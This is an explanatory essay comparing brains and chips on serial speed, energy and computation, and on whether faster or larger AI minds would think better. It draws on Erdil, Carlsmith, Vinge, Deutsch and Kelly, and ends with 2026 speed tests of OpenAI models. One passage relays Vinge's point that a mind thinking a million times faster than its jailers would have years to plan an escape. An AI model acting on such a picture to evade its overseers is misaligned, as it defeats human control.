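Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two corners can seem nearest. When the cube's apparent orientation flips, the viewer's judgement of every corner and edge changes at once. Their model has 26 units joined by 138 links. Each unit represents one judgement, such as that one corner is closer than another, and it excites units for compatible judgements while suppressing units for conflicting ones. Because all the units influence one another at the same time, the network settles on one consistent reading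 of the whole cube without a central program that checks the judgements in turn.

This kind of computing needs many connections. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while a component on a conventional chip of the time rarely fed more than about six. Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronics switched a million times faster than neurons, but considered the shortage of connections a much more serious problem in building a brain-like machine.

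Chips have since become far more parallel than von Neumann expected. Those that run today's AI systems contain hundreds of thousands of multipliers working side by side. *Of Brains and Computers*, which compares the two on performance, bandwidth and energy, says ideas already pass between neuroscience and chip design, though in small increments.

The hundred-step rule limits only quick judgements. At the same 5 milliseconds a step, a person who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 steps. But the brain can't get through a long sequence quickly, and Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms in computing are hard to run in parallel. For example, a weather forecasting program has to calculate the state of the air at noon before it can calculate the state at one minute past. A mind that combined the brain's parallel pattern recognition with a chip's speed at sequential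 steps would be better equipped for such work than a brain or a chip alone.

### A thousand operations for each spike

Bostrom's ratio of ten million compares a tick with a spike, and a spike does much more than a tick. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, try to allow for this. Their calculation amounts to

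speed-up = f / (r × k)

where f is the number of times a transistor can switch in a second, r is the number of times a fast neuron can spike in a second, and k is the number of switches that must happen one after another to do the work of one spike. They take f as a billion, r as 100 and k as 1,000, which gives a speed-up of 10,000.

The argument depends on k counting only the steps that must happen in sequence. If copying the effect of a spike took a million transistors switching at once, the machine would have to be larger, but k would still be 1. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a spike whose strength changes 999 times as it travels along the fibre, each change depending on the last, and consider this assumption generous to the neuron. Given their other figures, k would have to reach ten million to eliminate the chip's speed advantage.

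They acknowledge that their comparison covers passing a spike along but not the process that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how much computation that process takes, but say they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in series. The figure of 10,000 describes what physics permits, given enough hardware to serve every neuron at once and a program that thinks as a person does, neither of which exists. They don't offer it as a forecast of what a full simulation of a neuron would require.

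### Erdil's objection

The researcher Ege Erdil had already criticized this style of argument in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024). He asked how long an actual AI chip takes to produce a token, the piece of text that a language model generates in one step. He used Nvidia's A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second.

1. A single tick accomplishes nothing useful. Reading a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
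2. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Because the small delays add up, even the smallest matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,300 ticks.
3. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the whole chip took at least 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.
4. A typical large model had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to run in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds.
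5. The model needs each token before it can start on the next, so it could write at most 1 / 0.02 = 50 tokens a second.

The chip could process many people's requests together in those 20 milliseconds, so its total throughput was far higher than 50 tokens a second, but no single response could be generated faster than that. Each token took 28 million clock ticks, so the ratio of ten million between a tick and a spike was a poor guide to how fast the chip produced text.

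In the discussion under the post, Erdil estimated that the model's 50 tokens a second came to roughly 20 words, about 20 times faster than a quick typist writing one word a second. He put computers' speed advantage over people at multiplying whole numbers at a factor of ten billion or more. He argued that a system's serial speed falls as its tasks become harder and more general, so a calculator's speed advantage over people cannot be assumed for a language model. He also gave the example of chess, saying that in 1997 an ordinary home computer, despite its fast clock, could match the best human players only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they did. Another commenter doubted that more time would have been enough.

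Hardware has since passed 50 tokens a second, which was not a physical limit. The 100 microseconds behind that figure assumed that the operator wanted to keep an expensive chip fully occupied. An operator who cares more about latency can leave part of the chip idle, split each multiplication among several chips, or keep the model's numbers in memory closer to the multipliers. The rest of the argument still holds, because a token still depends on a long chain of operations that each last many ticks.

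His figures also allow a fairer comparison with the hundred-step rule. A matrix multiplication and a round of neural firing are different, but both combine thousands of signals at once, so they are more comparable than a clock tick and a spike. A round of firing takes the brain about 5 milliseconds, and a matrix multiplication took the A100 0.1 milliseconds. By that rough measure the chip was 50 times faster, which is a real advantage but far less than ten million times.

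One reader objected that a neuron's spike is no closer to a thought than a chip's clock tick is. Erdil agreed, but took this as a reason to use neither, and preferred to compare total computation. If 8 billion people each perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, humanity performs 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, and AI systems that performed far more would, in one important sense, be thinking faster than we do. But total computation measures throughput. Latency is the right measure of whether one digital mind could think faster than one person, and the dispute over latency continued.

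### Whether much faster hardware is possible

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book revived the argument. Some readers called the calculation a basic mistake and pointed to Erdil's post. Defenders of the calculation replied that Erdil had worked out how quickly the chips of the time ran the models of the time, whereas the book's calculation concerns how many steps have to happen in series on hardware that engineers could build. On that reading, a neuron's complexity is not an objection if most of it can run in parallel. A thousand ticks per spike also leaves time for about 125 multiplications in series, since an ordinary processor takes around eight ticks to multiply two numbers.

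An engineer who works on AI chips had already described a suitable machine in the comments under Erdil's post. An H100, the successor to the A100, contains about 560,000 multipliers, which all the connections in a large model have to share. The engineer proposed giving each connection its own multiplier. A model with 175 billion connections, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, would need as many multipliers as 310,000 H100s contain, but each layer could then finish within a few ticks. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than the brain.

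Erdil answered that the machine's size would slow it down. A network as large as the brain might need 10¹⁵ multipliers, which at the H100's density would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock that synchronised the whole area could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer had assumed that the brain performs 1,000 steps a second, so the machine's speed advantage would shrink from a million times to 300 times. The engineer replied that nobody would use a single clock, because thousands of separate chips could each run on their own clock and send results by optical fibre.

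Separate clocks solve the problem of synchronizing the chips, but signals still take time to travel between chips, and the next layer cannot start until they arrive. A very large machine would therefore spend much of its time waiting for signals, however fast its transistors were. Packing the chips closer together shortens the distances but makes the heat harder to remove. The engineer also conceded that there was no commercial reason to build such a machine, because the same chips earn more when many users share them at lower speed.

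### Power density and energy

Another commenter under Erdil's post defended the clock-speed argument by comparing power density, the power that a material uses and gives off as heat per cubic centimetre. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick. The brain gives off about 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, which is 100,000 times less. Chip makers usually turn extra power into speed by raising the clock rate, and they have already pushed silicon to about 5 billion ticks a second, where it starts to run into physical limits. The brain is nowhere near any such limit. The commenter therefore argued that if anyone worked out how to run the brain's computations on silicon, they could run them much faster almost at once.

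This argument is better than the bare ratio of clock speeds because it explains where the extra speed would come from, but its number is only rough. The usual estimate of the brain's power is 20 watts, which halves the ratio. The calculation also leaves out the fans, pipes and heat sinks that cool the chip, which take up far more room than the chip does.

Critics reply that the brain's slowness may be what allows it to use so little energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 chip, which Erdil estimates performs about as many operations per second, draws 700. For an animal that has to find its own food, a very large number of slow units may be the best use of limited energy.

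Speed has to be paid for in power. If one second of human-level thinking costs e joules, then running it s times faster takes

P = s × e

watts. At the brain's own efficiency e is 20, so a mind 10,000 times faster would need 200 kilowatts. At the H100's it would need 7 megawatts. A large data centre can supply either, so energy does not rule out the speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It does make fast minds expensive. The same 7 megawatts would run 10,000 minds at human speed, and an owner would have to decide whether one very fast thinker was worth more than a small town of ordinary ones. A speed-up of a million would take 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

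That calculation assumes that the energy per operation stays the same as the machine speeds up, and much of the energy goes to moving data. The brain stores its long-term memories where it computes, as a neuroscientist pointed out to Carlsmith (whose report on the brain's computing power is discussed below), while an ordinary computer has to fetch numbers from a separate memory. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay arguing that the brain is close to the practical limits, puts the basic energy needed to send one bit along an ordinary wire at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per nanometre, or 0.16 to 1.6 trillionths of a joule per centimetre. If a brain-like machine moved 10¹⁴ bits one centimetre every second, its wiring alone would use 16 to 160 watts, which is between about as much as the entire brain uses and several times more. If the machine ran ten thousand times faster, the wiring would use up to 1.6 megawatts.

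*Brain Efficiency* is about how far machines could improve after they match the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. If it is already near the limit, a machine that matches it will have used up most of the possible gains. A digital mind could be faster than a person in either case, since a chip can always run faster by using more power. The brain's efficiency determines how cheap such minds could become, and so how many there might be.

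### Estimates of the brain's total computation

The comparison with an H100 assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which nobody has measured. These are floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough for any task the brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

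In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the work, he compares his task to planning a bridge. If the only existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough, but not that a machine needs that much.

Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on signals between cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections at which one neuron affects another, and he assumed the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He expected the same range to cover the process that determines whether a neuron fires, and probably learning as well.

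An older estimate shows how much depends on the firing rate. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and called the result 10¹⁷. With Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the same sum gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. (The lower rate does not affect the argument about serial speed, which depends on how soon a neuron can respond and not on how often it usually does.)

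Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to start from a part whose job a computer can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a program needs 10⁹ calculations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different levels of light. Carlsmith found that neural networks trained to predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain. He gave these figures little weight, because the networks may use far more computation than the job requires.

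An upper limit comes from physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

E = k T ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each useful operation involves at least a few erasures, the brain cannot be doing much more than 10²¹ of them. Carlsmith found this persuasive but not airtight.

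Plausible estimates of the brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 10¹³, one H100 could do the work of a hundred brains, using about 7 watts for each. At 10¹⁷, matching one brain would take 100 H100s and 70 kilowatts. The brain's power use is well established at 20 watts, but nobody yet knows how much computation it does with that power, so chips may already be more efficient than brains or thousands of times less efficient.

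Counting operations also leaves out other things a mind needs, such as memory and communication. Carlsmith assumed these would be adequate, but noted that they often limit computers in practice. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's internal communication instead. Its measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the number of times a message passes along a link in a network each second. It estimates the brain's performance at between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, up to ten times better than the supercomputers of the day. Matching that performance would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

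Estimates of memory differ even more. Bostrom cites one estimate that an adult has stored a billion bits, which is much less than a cheap phone holds. But Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the brain, storing the strength of every connection would have taken 10,000 terabytes, 80 million times as much. Bostrom's figure covers what a person has learned, while Izhikevich's covers the network that does the learning. Computers hold more than brains by the first measure, but it is doubtful that they do by the second.

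The largest omission is the software. In 1998 Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second by 2008 at the latest. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the upper end of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. Creating such a program also takes computation. One network that Carlsmith mentions uses 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took 10¹⁹, a billion times more, to train.

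### Which quantities favour which

The table separates the comparisons that have a clear answer from those that don't. It covers only the hardware and doesn't address whether a faster mind would be more intelligent.

| Quantity | Brains | Chips | Which has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Up to about 200 spikes a second | About 2 billion ticks a second | Chips |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light | Chips |
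| Exact copying | Not possible | Routine | Chips |
| Total power | About 20 watts | 700 watts for one H100 | Brains |
| Direct connections per unit | Thousands | About six on a conventional chip in 1987 | Brains |
| Energy for the same mental work | 20 joules per second of thought | 7 watts to 70 kilowatts, depending on how much the brain computes | Unknown |
| Storage | 10⁹ to 8 × 10¹⁶ bits | Expandable | Unknown for what a mind needs |
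| Serial steps to do the work of one spike | One spike | 1,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume | Unknown |
| Speed of a whole line of human-level thought | About 100 steps in half a second | No agreed estimate | Unknown |

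## Arguments over whether faster thinking is better thinking

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* describes a machine that thinks as a person does but 10,000 times faster. Such a machine would get through a year of thought in 53 minutes. It would reach a person's conclusions sooner, but it might never reach one that a person could not have reached eventually. Writers on AI have disagreed for more than thirty years about how much that matters.

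### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which minds more intelligent than ours drive progress beyond anything we can foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about this kind of mind, and that "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different. He gives the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge allows that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

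Vernor Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity, meaning a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, could be dangerous. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have about ten years to plan an escape for every five minutes of the jailers' time.

A short calculation shows when speed can make up for a lack of skill. If a mind has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

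1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts will include a success more than 99 per cent of the time. A fast mind that can recognise a correct answer will then look much like a clever one. If the chance is zero, as it is for a dog faced with a proof, no number of attempts will help. The disagreement is about whether there are important problems that no human being has any chance of solving.

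Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his book. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster, while a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice. He adds a third kind, collective superintelligence, which is made of many smaller minds and is best at tasks that divide into parts. In the summary's example, someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

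Faster thinking can be hard to tell from better thinking from the outside. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing the book for Scientific American in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, imagines a machine that arrives at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about space and time. Einstein took about a decade, so a copy of his mind running 88,000 times faster could do the same, and in either case an observer would see only that the machine had outclassed every living physicist.

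Bostrom argues that the three kinds of superintelligence have different "direct reach", meaning that they are good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A mind of higher quality could plausibly design faster hardware, but it is less certain that a faster mind could design one of higher quality. A sped-up copy of a good AI researcher might discover how to do it, because human researchers already have at least some chance of doing so. Speeding up a dog's mind would not help, because a dog has no chance of making that discovery.

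### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, denies that any mind could be as far above ours as ours are above dogs'. He argues this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion, quotes the main passages.

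Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives the part of the argument that concerns hardware:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer, which has a complete set of elementary operations, can carry out the computations of any other computer if it has enough time and memory.
3. Human brains are universal in this sense.
4. Brains can therefore think anything that an artificial mind can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, and technology can remove those limits.

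The other part concerns software. Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. He finds the idea of a realm that only superhuman minds could understand no more credible than the supernatural.

Deutsch does not claim that speed would turn a dog into a person. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind, but only after intricate changes to its neurons, an idea close to Vinge's rewired dog. But Vinge expected at least one more step of the same kind above people, while Deutsch thinks that becoming a universal explainer is the last step.

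The hardware argument is sound, but "enough time" can be very long. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. A person imitating it with pencil and paper, at one operation a second, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thought.

The person might also understand none of it. One reader in the online discussion says he could in principle calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, by following its rules, yet have nothing to say about what the result means. Another argues that the understanding would belong to the person and the paper together. A defender of Deutsch replies that Deutsch treats explaining as a separate ability from computing. This is a fair reading, but it means the mathematics of universal computers cannot prove that people are universal explainers.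 Such a proof would be hard to find anyway, because people could not list the ideas that no person can think of.

Patel raises a more practical objection in *David Deutsch*. He says that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. If they could never understand quantum computing, he argues, then not all people are universal explainers. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, the difference is in what people have learned and want to learn. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch may be right, but his answer is hard to test because a lack of motivation or the wrong background could explain almost any failure.

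Rees's suggestion does not require anything supernatural either. A theory could be lawful and still require someone to track a thousand interacting parts at once. Deutsch would call this a shortage of memory and supply more of it. So the dispute is partly about whether tools can supply the kind of speed and memory that understanding needs. Deutsch points out that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing. Vinge also counted tools as an increase in intelligence, and guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test.

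Patel doubts that people can easily increase the brain's own speed and memory, and the evidence on implants supports him so far. One participant in the online discussion expects that if his brain gradually gained new hardware, his future self could understand anything. But he doubts that his future self could explain it to his present self, just as he could not explain semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self.

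### What a million-fold speed-up does for a search

Many problems require a search through possible sequences of choices, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. For example, a lock with 40 switches, each either up or down, has 2⁴⁰ settings, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tries a million settings a second takes up to 13 days to open it, and one that is a million times faster takes up to about a second. But if the lock has 20 more switches, the faster machine also takes up to about 13 days.

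In general, if each step offers b options, a machine that is s times faster can search

log s / log b

steps further in the same time. For a million-fold speed-up and two options, that comes to 20 steps. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, so a plain search gains only 3.9 half-moves, a half-move being one player's turn.

Chess programs can gain more by pruning, which means skipping lines of play that cannot affect the decision. Once a program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. If it always examined the best move first, it would search as though each position had about six moves, the square root of 35. The same speed-up would then add about 7.8 half-moves. Searching nearly four moves further ahead for each player could well decide a game, because the opponent only has to overlook one threat at that depth. But games often last 80 half-moves,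 so even the faster program usually could not search from the opening to the end.

Pruning is a better method, and its value is comparable to that of the faster hardware. A plain search eight half-moves deep covers about 2.3 trillion final positions, while one with ideal pruning covers about 3 million, or 750,000 times fewer. Narrowing the search in ways like this therefore matters a great deal. But Deutsch goes too far when he credits it with every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, because faster processors also helped.

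Sometimes a better method removes almost the whole search. Suppose a driver wants the quickest route to a place 50 blocks east and 50 blocks north, and drives only east or north. There are about 10²⁹ possible routes. A machine that checked a billion of them a second would take 3.2 trillion years, and a machine a million times faster would still take 3.2 million years. A person with a pencil could instead work outward from the start, writing the shortest time to reach each corner on a map. The driver can arrive at a corner only from the south or the west, so each new corner requires two additions and a comparison. At ten seconds per corner, all 2,601 corners would take a little over seven hours.

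Speed is much more valuable when the work grows slowly with the size of the problem. If each item in a list needs one step, a million-fold speed-up reduces 114 years of work to an hour. If the task is to compare every pair of items, the faster machine can handle a list a thousand times as long in the same time. Speed is also decisive for an exponential problem that is just out of reach, like the lock with 40 switches.

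The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that many important problems are of the exponential kind. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Bengio's suggestion that AI may meet "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. Computers would then become about as clever as people, with quicker access to much more knowledge. Bengio, who presents the idea as an informed guess, thinks it could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours.

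Even if this limit is real, it may leave plenty of room above human ability. Finding the shortest route through a thousand towns is very hard, but delivery companies manage with routes that are slightly too long, and a machine could outperform people by finding better approximations. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly concludes that forecasting has real limits, but that they set no meaningful upper bound on what AI could do.

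The history of science suggests that additional thinking may produce fewer and fewer discoveries. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* counted major advances on four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and a physicist gave research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as an example. The first experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, involved putting a sheet on a base and attaching a few wires. Later ones needed several materials in precisely aligned layers, all perfectly clean. Nobody else in the discussion checked the counts, and they cannot show which explanation is right. If discoveries do get harder, a fast mind would need some of its extra speed just to maintain the old rate of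 progress.

### What extra memory adds

A larger memory helps only if its owner can find the right fact and combine it with others. A person can find an entry in a sorted list of a million in at most 20 looks, because each look halves the part that remains, but only if they know which entry to look for.

Combining facts is harder, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. A million facts form 500 billion pairs and about 170,000 trillion triples. A machine that examined a million combinations a second would need about six days for the pairs and more than 5,000 years for the triples. Doubling the number of facts would make the triples take eight times as long. A mind with a good sense of which facts belong together would ignore nearly all the combinations.

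People have often had the knowledge they needed but failed to combine it. According to *Think Twice* (2013), an essay on what greater intelligence might achieve, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the technology they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight did not take place until 1783. More storage would not have helped them, but a better idea of what to try might have.

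General rules also require people to ignore detail. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that this makes forgetting useful. In their view, memory exists to guide decisions, and a brain that lets details fade is less likely to rely on outdated information or to mistake the accidents of one event for a pattern.

For example, suppose the time a bus journey takes varies at random, typically by five minutes either side of its average, and a passenger remembers 100 journeys perfectly. She could predict today's journey time from the most similar journey she remembers, with the same weather and driver. If those details make no difference, her prediction includes that day's random delays, and her typical error is 5 × √2, or 7.1 minutes. If she uses the average of all 100 journeys instead, her typical error falls to about 5.0 minutes.

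A computer could do this without forgetting anything, since it could store every journey and also calculate the average. So the argument does not show that perfect recall harms a mind that has enough storage. It does show that perfect recall is not enough, because the passenger, or her implant, still has the difficult task of working out which details to ignore.

### Waiting for the outside world

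Even a mind with excellent methods has to wait for events that faster thinking can't speed up. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this argument in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the literature and thinking about it. Researchers need new experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. To a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours, a cell culture that takes one day to grow would seem to take 27 years. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking can only halve the total.

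Kelly overstates his case when he adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. *Think Twice* points out that Einstein developed special relativity while working at a patent office. He used results that other physicists already had, so existing data can contain discoveries that nobody has yet made. The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of Kelly's argument, says that persistent researchers sometimes succeed where cleverer ones fail. That may be true, but a machine that never tires would be persistent too.

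François Chollet, an AI researcher, extended the argument from laboratories to society in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's claim that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". People think with the help of tools, books and one another, so speeding up a single brain improves only one part of the system. This is a strong objection to expecting much from one fast mind working alone, but it is weaker against thousands of fast minds that share their results. They could build up knowledge at their own pace wherever they did not have to wait for the physical world.

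### Better experiments and simulations

*Think Twice* replies to Kelly that researchers can shorten the wait by running experiments faster, more efficiently or in parallel, or by choosing better experiments. It suggests that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments to learn what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

For example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain microbe, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A cleverer researcher gives each chemical a different number written in ten binary digits and prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests run in the same week, and the mixtures that kill the microbe show which digits of the right chemical's number are 1. This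 assumes that the tests are reliable and the chemicals do not interfere with one another.

The better design saves more than nine years, and a person thinking at ordinary speed can come up with it. A faster mind without the idea would save almost nothing, because nearly all of the 500 weeks is spent waiting. But no design removes the final week, so Kelly is right that the microbe sets a minimum time.

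*Think Twice* also argues that a good mind can draw conclusions from very little data. In one experiment, half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence about discovery than it seems, because the participants had already seen Napoleon's portrait and used the 168 bits only to pick him out from faces they knew.

Simulation is another way to avoid waiting. Vinge observes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can imagine the consequences of an action and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected a similar leap from machines that run such simulations much faster than people do. Kelly accepts that simulations will speed up science, but says that researchers must still check them against the real thing, which happens at its own pace. A simulation can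 replace more real-world testing when its designers know the rules better. A chess program can accurately simulate a million games against itself because the rules of chess are complete. But nobody can yet write down the rules by which a cell ages, so a simulation of an aging cell would mostly reproduce its designers' guesses.

Research on AI itself may suffer least from outside delays, since most of its experiments run on computers. But *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, identifies two obstacles to AI systems rapidly improving their own software. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new system could take months. Forethought expects these obstacles to slow progress but finds plausible ways around them. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that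 AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. That tenfold acceleration is a thousandth of the 10,000-fold speed-up that physics may allow for thought.

### Contests that speed can win

In some situations, acting first is an advantage. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that speed, accuracy and intelligence can each partly substitute for the others in controlling a machine. A crude robot hand can do surprising things if its controller corrects it every few milliseconds. A share trader who is a billionth of a second faster than a rival may win most of the trades. AlphaStar, an AI system that played the strategy game *StarCraft*, could direct its units with superhuman speed and precision. Researchers limit the speed of such systems because they want to see better strategy, but a real opponent would have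 no reason to accept a limit.

Branwen admits that the substitution can become inefficient at the extremes, where a slightly smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed. His clearest example is a robot that uses a high-speed camera to play rock-paper-scissors. It watches the human hand begin to form a shape and makes the winning shape before the person can notice the delay. The robot can win every round without knowing anything about its opponent. If both players had to write down their choices beforehand, the robot would do no better than chance.

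## Tests of AI systems given more speed, time or memory

AI companies now run the same language model at several speeds. A language model is a program plus billions of numbers, called weights, which it acquires in training. Moving the weights to faster hardware leaves the model's knowledge and way of reasoning essentially unchanged, so any difference in the results should come from speed. Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and give the model more time to think, or a better record of what it has already done. These experiments come closer than any others to testing whether a faster mind with more memory would be more intelligent.

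### One model at fourteen times the speed

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of customers Ultrafast, a new mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the model generates up to 750 tokens a second in this mode, up to 14 times its standard speed. That puts the standard speed at about 54 tokens a second, close to the 50 that Erdil calculated for an Nvidia A100. By Erdil's conversion, 750 tokens is about 300 words, so the model can write more than a hundred times as fast as people talk.

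The standard speed is low mainly because of the time it takes to move data. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, keeps most of the weights in separate memory beside it and has to fetch them again for every token. For a single user, this sets a ceiling of

tokens per second = B / W

where B is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second and W is the number of bytes of weights that each token requires. Suppose a model needs 100 gigabytes of weights per token and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then write at most 50 tokens a second, however fast its multipliers are. Serving many customers with each fetch raises throughput but not this ceiling.

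Cerebras, the American company whose hardware runs Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol, avoids the fetching. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras makes one giant chip from a whole wafer. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that each chip has 44 gigabytes of memory on it, so the weights can stay next to the circuits that use them. A larger model has its layers spread across several wafers, and every token passes through the wafers in turn. The 100-gigabyte model in the example would need three wafers. The token still has to go through the layers one after another, so the serial chain in Erdil's argument remains.

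A model can also run faster without keeping all its weights on the chip. In October 2026 OpenAI also offered an Ultrafast mode for its newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Running on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, this mode generates tokens up to 8 times faster than Astra's standard mode, according to Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. The figures of 14 and 8 are both maximums reported by companies that sell the service or the chips.

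### How much sooner a task finishes

Token speed measures how fast an answer appears once the model starts writing. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that users also wait for the model to process the input and for search engines, other tools and outside systems to respond. It adds that OpenAI did not publish a method for showing how many requests reach the maximum speed.

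On 31 July 2026, Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds on whole tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with reasoning effort set to medium each time. Er reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality.

Amdahl's law explains how a 14-fold gain can shrink to 5.6. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a fraction f of the original time goes on the part that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

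S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

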